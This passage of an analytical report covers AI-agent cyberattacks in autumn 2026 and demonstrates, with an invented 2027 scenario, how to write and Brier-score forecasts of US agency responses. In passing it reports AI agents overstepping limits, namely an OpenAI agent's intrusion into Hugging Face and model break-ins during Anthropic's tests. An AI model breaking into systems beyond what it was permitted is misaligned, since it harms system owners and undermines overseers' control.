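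The idea that the White House prefers new bodies to old plans is harder to judge. When asked about the leadership changes, a spokeswoman cited the Super Intelligence Force as evidence that the president takes cybersecurity seriously, but the president had created it before most of the disclosures. Countershift is also new, but it is a temporary campaign by an agency with an existing role. Neither replaced Directive 41, and the White House did not have to choose between the directive and the new efforts.

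The prediction about developers failed mainly because the attackers chose different models from those used in 2025. Most Artex users connected to Chinese models, so American developers had few accounts to ban. Companies that run cloud services or defend networks saw the attacks instead. A forecaster should check which model an attack used before assuming that the model's developer will be the first to know.

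### What was in print before the attacks

Several people had published warnings in time. *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) reported a letter from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others that described a narrow "defenders' window" before AI attacks became more sophisticated. Criminals were already using Artex in the month the letter appeared, so the letter was right about the direction of the threat, but defenders had less time than it suggested. Some signatories sold AI for defense, so they had a reason to raise the alarm whether or not an attack was near.

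On September 23, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, asked for clear federal accountability for protecting infrastructure from AI. This recommendation can't be scored as a prediction, though it implies that they saw accountability as unclear. By October 5, Geller was reporting doubts about the new task force's expertise and partnerships. On November 2, Geller reported a warning that the task force could struggle without CISA. This comes closest to a forecast, but it included no date and no event that would prove it wrong.

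The experts who advised GAO named fragmented regulation and insufficient data sharing as key challenges for cyber defenders. GAO published their views in November, in the middle of the disclosures, so they describe the problem rather than predict it. Nearly everything else in the scorecard is hindsight, including the failures. The failures are still useful because it is hard to make a model look good by inventing wrong predictions for it.

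### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada and the United Kingdom each have one technical authority for civilian cybersecurity. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is part of Canada's signals intelligence agency, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the British equivalent. Each centre combines work that the United States divides between CISA and the NSA, though police still investigate the crimes. If divided authority explains the American response, Canada and the United Kingdom should have coordinated better than the United States did.

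Canada offers some support for this. Its centre published both the three-hour finding and the advice to defenders, so Canadian companies had an obvious place to look. But the centre did not speak for the government about its own breach. On November 30 the office of Canada's chief information officer, which is in a different department, announced that it might take some public web pages and services offline while staff applied patches. This resembles the American division of responsibility, in which CISA advises and the owner of a network decides what to switch off.

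Less is publicly known about Britain. CyberScoop reported in November that the British centre was tracking a rise in AI-assisted hacks, and The Record reported on November 27 that the government had taken services offline after a "cyber incident". The Record's report does not establish that the intruders used AI, and too little detail is public to compare how quickly British offices warned each other.

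Having one authority did not clearly produce earlier public warnings. Germany and Switzerland also have a lead cyber agency, and their alerts came in the last week of November, shortly before CISA's guide but well after the FBI's alert. The comparison is rough because the Swiss agency was announcing the first such attacks it had confirmed in Switzerland, and intruders may have reached that country later.

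The joint guide makes Canada and the United States harder to compare, because their agencies gave defenders some of the same advice. The two countries still differed in how many agencies a victim might call. An American utility could reasonably have called its local FBI office, CISA or its own sector's department, and in December the FBI was encouraging such calls. A Canadian utility had a simpler choice for technical help. Auditors in the three countries could establish whether the simpler choice led to faster repairs by asking victims whom they called first and how long they waited for an answer.

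## Writing and scoring a forecast

Several explanations of the autumn 2026 attacks look convincing mainly because nobody had to commit to them beforehand. A forecaster avoids this by writing down questions, deadlines and probabilities before anyone knows the outcome, and scoring the probabilities afterward. A single invented attack can illustrate every step.

### The scenario

Suppose that in one week of March 2027, AI agents disrupt several regional utilities and a contractor that processes payments for a federal agency. Some customers of two electric companies lose power, a water utility has to run its pumps by hand, and the contractor stops sending payments. By Friday investigators have traced the agents to a model from an American developer but do not know who was directing the agents.

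Under the annex to Directive 41, the response involves the FBI and CISA, along with the Department of Energy and the EPA because of the utilities and the Treasury because of the payments. The contractor matters most to CISA, whose orders cover systems that contractors run for civilian agencies but do not cover utilities.

The forecast is conditional. It predicts what agencies would do if this attack happened and does not estimate how likely the attack is. If nothing close enough happens by the end of 2027, the questions go unscored. The forecaster should decide now what "close enough" means. Here it means an attack involving at least two utilities, one federal contractor and a model from an American company. The probabilities are based on information that was public in early December 2026.

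### Writing the questions

Each question needs an act, a deadline and a source that settles the answer. Most deadlines are counted from day zero, the first day a company, an agency or a national news outlet publicly links at least two of the disruptions to AI agents.

| | Question | Deadline | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the public learn of a formal Cyber Unified Coordination Group? | 7 days | A statement from the White House or a member agency, or reports in two national outlets |
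| 2 | Does CISA publish an emergency directive about the attacks? | 72 hours | CISA's public list of directives |
| 3 | Does a private firm disclose the attacks before any federal agency does? | Day zero | The earliest dated statement in an organization's own name |
| 4 | Does the developer receive a legal order to suspend or restrict the model? | 14 days | The order, a court filing, the developer's statement, or reports in two national outlets |
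| 5 | Do officials of two agencies publicly make rival claims to lead the response? | 14 days | Published remarks by named officials |
| 6 | Does the government adopt a new binding rule that officials link to the attacks? | 1 year | The Federal Register, where agencies publish rules, or the agency's own website |
| 7 | Does the developer publish its own written account? | 60 days | The developer's website |

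It helps to decide in advance how to treat borderline cases, because most disagreements about answers come from them. For example, an informal group like the one for Colonial Pipeline would not count under Question 1, because that group was not counted in the comparison set. A forecaster who wants to include informal groups has to recount the past cases with them included.

Question 3 needs a rule about leaks. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) relied on one person familiar with the matter to confirm the breach and on another who said the disruption was over. Neither spoke publicly for an agency, so under the rule in the table a report like that would not count as disclosure by anyone. Many American water utilities belong to cities, but they count as private firms here because the question is whether a federal agency discloses the incident first.

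In question 4, an order is an instruction that the developer can be punished for refusing. A warrant or subpoena for customer records does not count, since the FBI obtains those routinely. Officials may keep an order secret, so a "no" stays provisional until the end of 2027. It changes to "yes" if an order that arrived in time is revealed by then.

A forecast question should also specify which source determines an event's date. Press accounts gave different dates for CISA's guide to AI attack frameworks, but the agency emailed the bulletin, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), at 9:42 a.m. on December 1. A question that used the email's time stamp as the release date would have had one clear answer. Someone other than the forecaster should decide any cases that remain unclear.

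### Working out the first probability

A forecast starts with the comparison set of ten past incidents. If an outcome occurred in *k* of *n* incidents, a simple estimate of its probability in the next one is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This rule, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary incident with the outcome and one without it. It is used here mainly to avoid estimates of 0 or 100 percent from a small set. For example, none of nine incidents had a confirmed rival claim to the lead, so the rule gives 1/11, or 9 percent, instead of zero.

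Three of the nine incidents since Directive 41 led to a formal coordination group. The estimate is therefore (3 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 4/11, or 36 percent. The estimate counts "none known" as "no", so the true share could be somewhat higher.

The adjustments use odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 4/11 becomes odds of 4 to 7, or 0.57. The forecaster multiplies the odds by a factor for each new fact. A factor of 2 means that the fact is twice as likely to turn up in incidents that lead to a group as in incidents that do not, and a factor of 0.5 means that it is half as likely. Dividing the final odds by the odds plus one converts them back to a probability.

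| Step | Reason | Factor (judgment) | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 3 of 9 incidents | | 0.57 | 36% |
| Deadline | Officials announced the SolarWinds group on day three but took about two weeks to form the Salt Typhoon one | × 0.5 | 0.29 | 22% |
| Procedures | Directive 41 requires a group if the attack is significant and hits a listed infrastructure company, and any two of the agencies involved can request one | × 2 | 0.57 | 36% |
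| Players | No group is known to have formed in autumn 2026, and Jay Clayton can call the agencies together without one | × 0.5 | 0.29 | 22% |
| Frontier model | The developer's records tie the attacks together | × 1.5 | 0.43 | 30% |

The factor for procedures would be larger if regional utilities were certain to be on the DHS list, but some may be too small. The last factor reflects the evidence of a wider attack that was missing in November. *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach* (Ancell, 2026) reported that four agencies had been attacked and that officials cited no wider attack. In the scenario, one company's logs would make it much easier to treat the disruptions as a single campaign.

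Every factor is a judgment, and another careful forecaster would choose different ones, so it helps to check how much the answer depends on them. The result would be 46 percent if the factor for players were 1, and 22 percent if it were one third. A range of about 20 to 45 percent reflects the state of knowledge better than a single figure, but scoring requires a single figure, so the forecast is 30 percent.

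### Working out the second probability

CISA issued an emergency directive within 72 hours in two of the nine incidents, SolarWinds and Exchange Server. It took a week to issue one for Log4j. The count again excludes the OPM breach, this time because CISA did not yet exist. The estimate is (2 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 3/11, or 27 percent, which gives odds of 3 to 8, or 0.375.

| Step | Reason | Factor (judgment) | Odds | Probability |
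|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 2 of 9 incidents | | 0.375 | 27% |
| Procedures | Utilities fall outside CISA's orders, and there may be no shared product to disconnect | × 0.5 | 0.19 | 16% |
| Players | CISA had only an acting director when it issued the SolarWinds directive too | × 1 | 0.19 | 16% |
| Frontier model | CISA answered the autumn AI attacks with advice, and the developer can cut off the agents itself | × 0.67 | 0.125 | 11% |

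CISA's recent conduct supports the low figure. In *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, DiMolfetta (2026) described an October 27 order that gave agencies two days to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. A month later, CISA knew that intruders had used AI frameworks against federal agencies, but it had no new flaw for them to fix. In its bulletin, CISA only "urges" organizations to patch promptly, take systems off the open internet and strengthen logins. It referred readers to one of its existing directives for help deciding which updates to install first.

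The procedures factor is also the one most likely to be wrong. If investigators find that the agents entered the contractor's systems through a product that many civilian agencies use, a factor of 3 would be more reasonable than 0.5, and the probability would rise to 43 percent. The forecaster should write this condition next to the number before the attack, so that readers can see a later change was planned and not made to save the forecast.

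### The Brier score

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 30 percent forecast on question 1 scores 0.30² = 0.09 if no group forms and (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if one does. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

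Brier's original version adds the squared error for "it happens" to the squared error for "it does not", so its scores are twice as large as on the simpler scale. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) uses the original version. On it, a 90 percent forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not, compared with 0.01 and 0.81 on the simpler scale. Scores from two sources can be compared directly only if both use the same version.

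The score is useful because forecasters can expect to do worse if they exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 60 percent likely. Reporting 60 percent gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Reporting 75 percent gives 0.6 × 0.0625 + 0.4 × 0.5625 = 0.2625, which is worse. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), the source of this example, shows that small changes to a score can remove the property. If a platform weights the score by the share of a question's duration in which the forecaster took part, an exaggerated forecast can sometimes beat an honest one. The simplest safeguard is to score the original forecast once and score later updates separately.

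### Comparing the forecast with simpler ones

A good score, such as 0.05, may only mean that the questions were easy. To check, the forecaster scores two simpler forecasts on the same questions. The base-rate forecast uses the counts without adjustment. The naive forecast assumes that everyone follows the official plan. It gives 90 percent to whatever the plan calls for, 10 percent to whatever the plan makes unnecessary, and 50 percent where the plan leaves the matter open. Directive 41, for example, says a coordination group "shall serve as the primary method" of coordinating agencies in a significant incident, so the naive forecast for question 1 is 90 percent. The directive also says responders will generally leave it to victims to tell the public, so the naive forecast for question 3 is also 90 percent.

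The comparison set has no cases for questions 4 and 7, so their base rates come from AI episodes of 2025 and 2026. For question 4, one of four episodes led to a legal order to a developer, the Fable letter. The other three were the 2025 spying campaign, the break-ins during tests and the secret findings about encryption. For question 7, developers published their own accounts in all three break-in cases counted: Anthropic on the 2025 campaign, Anthropic on its test break-ins, and OpenAI on Hugging Face. *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (Otto, 2026) describes OpenAI's account, a technical report published in August, the month after the break-in. Three out of three is weak evidence, because a developer that stayed silent might never have appeared in the count.

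The outcomes in the last column are invented.

| Question | Forecast | Base rate | Official plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coordination group | 30% | 36% | 90% | No |
| 2. Emergency directive | 11% | 27% | 50% | No |
| 3. Private firm first | 80% | 73% | 90% | Yes |
| 4. Legal order to the developer | 15% | 33% | 10% | No |
| 5. Rival claims to lead | 15% | 9% | 10% | No |
| 6. New binding rule | 60% | 55% | 50% | Yes |
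| 7. Developer's own account | 85% | 80% | 50% | Yes |
| **Average Brier score** | **0.053** | **0.091** | **0.227** | |

The adjustments for the last five questions are smaller, and they are also judgments. Companies gave most of the early warnings in autumn 2026, which raises the forecast for question 3. The forecast for question 4 is well below its base rate because the Fable letter responded to a feared jailbreak, not an attack, and a developer would want to suspend the attackers anyway. Officials have also relied on voluntary measures since the letter. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) lists ten practices from NIST, CISA and the NSA, all of them optional, including those on reporting incidents.

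The forecast's error was 42 percent lower than the base-rate forecast's (1 − 0.053/0.091 = 0.42), but this figure depends heavily on single answers. If a group had formed on day five and everything else had stayed the same, the scores would have been 0.110 for the forecast, 0.131 for the base rates and 0.113 for the official plan, so the forecast and the official plan would have nearly tied. If no group had formed but Commerce had sent the developer an order, the base rates would have scored better than the forecast, 0.139 to 0.153.

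Seven questions about one attack therefore cannot show which method is best. Their answers are also related, since a president who takes personal charge could change several at once. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) recommends testing rival views on the same questions in open competition, and the tournament it describes used well over a hundred questions. A forecaster of agency behavior can get more practice on small events. CISA adds flaws to its catalog almost every week, and each addition can supply a question about a deadline or a joint advisory.

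A longer record also lets readers check calibration, or whether events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. Forecasters who give the base rate every time can be well calibrated and still useless. Forecasters also need resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to those that do not. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters in their tournament were well calibrated overall, but that forecasts of 100 percent made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70 percent of the time.

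### What research says about accuracy

#### Small samples

Nine incidents leave the true rate very uncertain. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, then after three groups in nine incidents there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between 15 and 61 percent. The adjustments in the first table stayed inside that range, so nine incidents could hardly have shown them to be wrong.

A few close cases still help. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, found that experts who listed similar past conflicts were right 60 percent of the time, well above the method's average, if they could think of at least two and had direct experience with the closest one. For a cyber incident, such an expert might be a former CISA official who worked on both the SolarWinds and Exchange incidents.

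Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their forecasts are right. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that in a study of decisions in conflicts, experts were right in 28 percent of the 68 forecasts they made with high confidence and 41 percent of the 35 they made with low confidence. The samples are small, so the difference may be chance, but there was no sign that more confident forecasts were more accurate.

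The most relevant evidence comes from four years of tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave some volunteers less than an hour of training, which improved their Brier scores by 6 to 12 percent, depending on the year. In the last year, trained forecasters could tick boxes for the principles they had used. Those who said they had used comparison classes, the training's name for comparison sets, averaged a standardized score of 0.17, against 0.42 for everyone who ticked any box.

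Two other boxes, "Know the power players and their preferences" and "norms and protocols of institutions", resemble the two models from political science. They were associated with scores of 0.36 and 0.44, respectively, and neither had a statistically significant link with accuracy. These results are a reason to start from the count and keep the adjustments modest, but they aren't a fair test of Allison's models, because the training on institutions was mostly about international ones and forecasters chose their own boxes. People may also have looked for comparison classes mainly on easier questions.

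A forecast based on the base rate can also score badly. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a government force would be in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Mellers and colleagues report that the best forecasters began at about 20 percent, the usual rate for such events over four months, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer with a piece of broken glass. The trained teams scored 1.44, on a scale where 2 is the worst, and untrained people working alone did slightly better at 1.31. One such result does not make 20 percent a bad forecast, since events with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five.

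#### Averaging forecasters

The average of several people's forecasts never scores worse than those people do on average, though it may score worse than the best of them. Suppose three people give question 1 probabilities of 10, 30 and 50 percent, which average 30 percent. If no group forms, their scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.117, while the averaged forecast scores 0.09. If a group does form, their scores average 0.517 and the averaged forecast scores 0.49. The gain is the same either way, and it grows as the forecasters disagree more.

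The evidence is less clear on whether forecasters should talk to each other. In the tournament's first year, trained forecasters were more accurate in teams, scoring 0.19 compared with 0.29 alone during the last week before a question closed. In Green and Armstrong's study, collaboration did not improve accuracy. Teams in the tournament had months to share articles and correct each other, while a cyber forecast may allow only an afternoon. A sensible compromise is for forecasters to write down their numbers privately, discuss their reasons, revise the numbers and then average them.

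Statisticians sometimes push an average forecast further from 50 percent, which they call extremizing. If several people each hold a different piece of evidence that a group will form, they may all say 70 percent when someone with all the evidence would say 90. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) studied this using forecasts from the tournament's best performers, called "superforecasters", 17 to 34 of whom had answered each question. Extremizing makes less sense for forecasts of agency behavior, because most forecasters have read the same few news reports. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) examines whether several weaker AI models can together beat a stronger one, but models that learned from the same articles may share the same mistakes.

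#### Splitting up questions

A forecaster can also divide a question into steps. The public learns of a formal group within a week only if officials treat the disruptions as one incident (say 70 percent), then set up the group (50 percent), and then disclose or leak its existence in time (75 percent). The product is 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.26, close to the 30 percent from the odds. If the two methods had disagreed widely, the forecaster would have needed to recheck at least one of the judgments.

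Long chains of steps are risky because small doubts multiply. Five steps at 80 percent each give a 33 percent chance overall. People also often leave out other routes to the same result. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several of the reasons, people should have assigned about 47 percent probability to "all other problems", but they assigned about 14 percent. A forecaster who splits question 4 into "Commerce sends a letter" and "a court issues an order" should therefore assign some probability to the use of a legal power that nobody has thought of.

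Some recent systems guard against reasoning backward from a favored answer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), one AI agent splits a question into one to five smaller ones, each with its own background and resolution rules. Other agents forecast these without seeing the original question. Human forecasters can do the same by giving each smaller question to a different colleague.

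### How forecasts go wrong

The easiest mistake to make with two flexible models is to explain any outcome after the fact. An explanation has this problem if it would have fit the opposite outcome equally well. For example, the separate FBI and CISA warnings in 2026 fit the bureaucratic politics model because the agencies were rivals, but a joint warning would also have fit it as a compromise. Forecasters can make this mistake harder to commit by writing down beforehand which result would count against their reasoning.

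A forecaster who treats a stated plan as behavior usually gives a probability near 100 percent with only an official document to support it. The FBI's cyber strategy of September 2026 includes the objective "Share Cyber Threat Intelligence with Urgency", but the FBI's alert on Artex came about three months after the first known misuse. Official timetables deserve the same suspicion. ExecutiveGov reported that the administration had delayed CISA's incident reporting rule until May 2026, and the administration missed that date too.

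Counting one case twice makes a small set look larger than it is. SolarWinds and Exchange Server appear as two incidents, but the responses overlapped, and the White House closed both groups on the same day, according to its *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021). If the two count as one, the starting estimate for question 1 is (2 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 30 percent, instead of 36 percent. Double counting can also happen across steps. The autumn 2026 breaches already lower the factor for players, so adding them to the count as well would use the same evidence twice. A forecaster can check for double counting by removing one incident at a time and seeing whether the answer changes sharply.

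Personnel changes affect the players factor most, and a forecast that ignores them usually names someone who has left. The Senate could confirm a CISA director before March. If it does and Kirsten Davies replaces Clayton as National Cyber Director, one person will no longer hold so many of the coordinating jobs. Raising the factor from 0.5 to 0.75 would then raise the probability for question 1 to 39 percent. Regular updating seems to improve forecasts. The tournament's superforecasters made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.4 for people working alone.

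Publishing a forecast can change what agencies do. If a widely read forecast predicts that CISA and the Treasury will give companies conflicting advice, officials may agree on a joint text to avoid embarrassment. Signs of this include an official mentioning the forecast or an agency changing the relevant procedure soon after publication. Attackers can also read forecasts, and they can learn how much time they have from one that identifies the slowest step in a response. A forecaster can give such details to the agencies privately and leave a sealed, dated copy with someone outside the project until the deadline passes. If officials then fix the problem, the forecast will score worse, so the forecaster should record that they had seen it.
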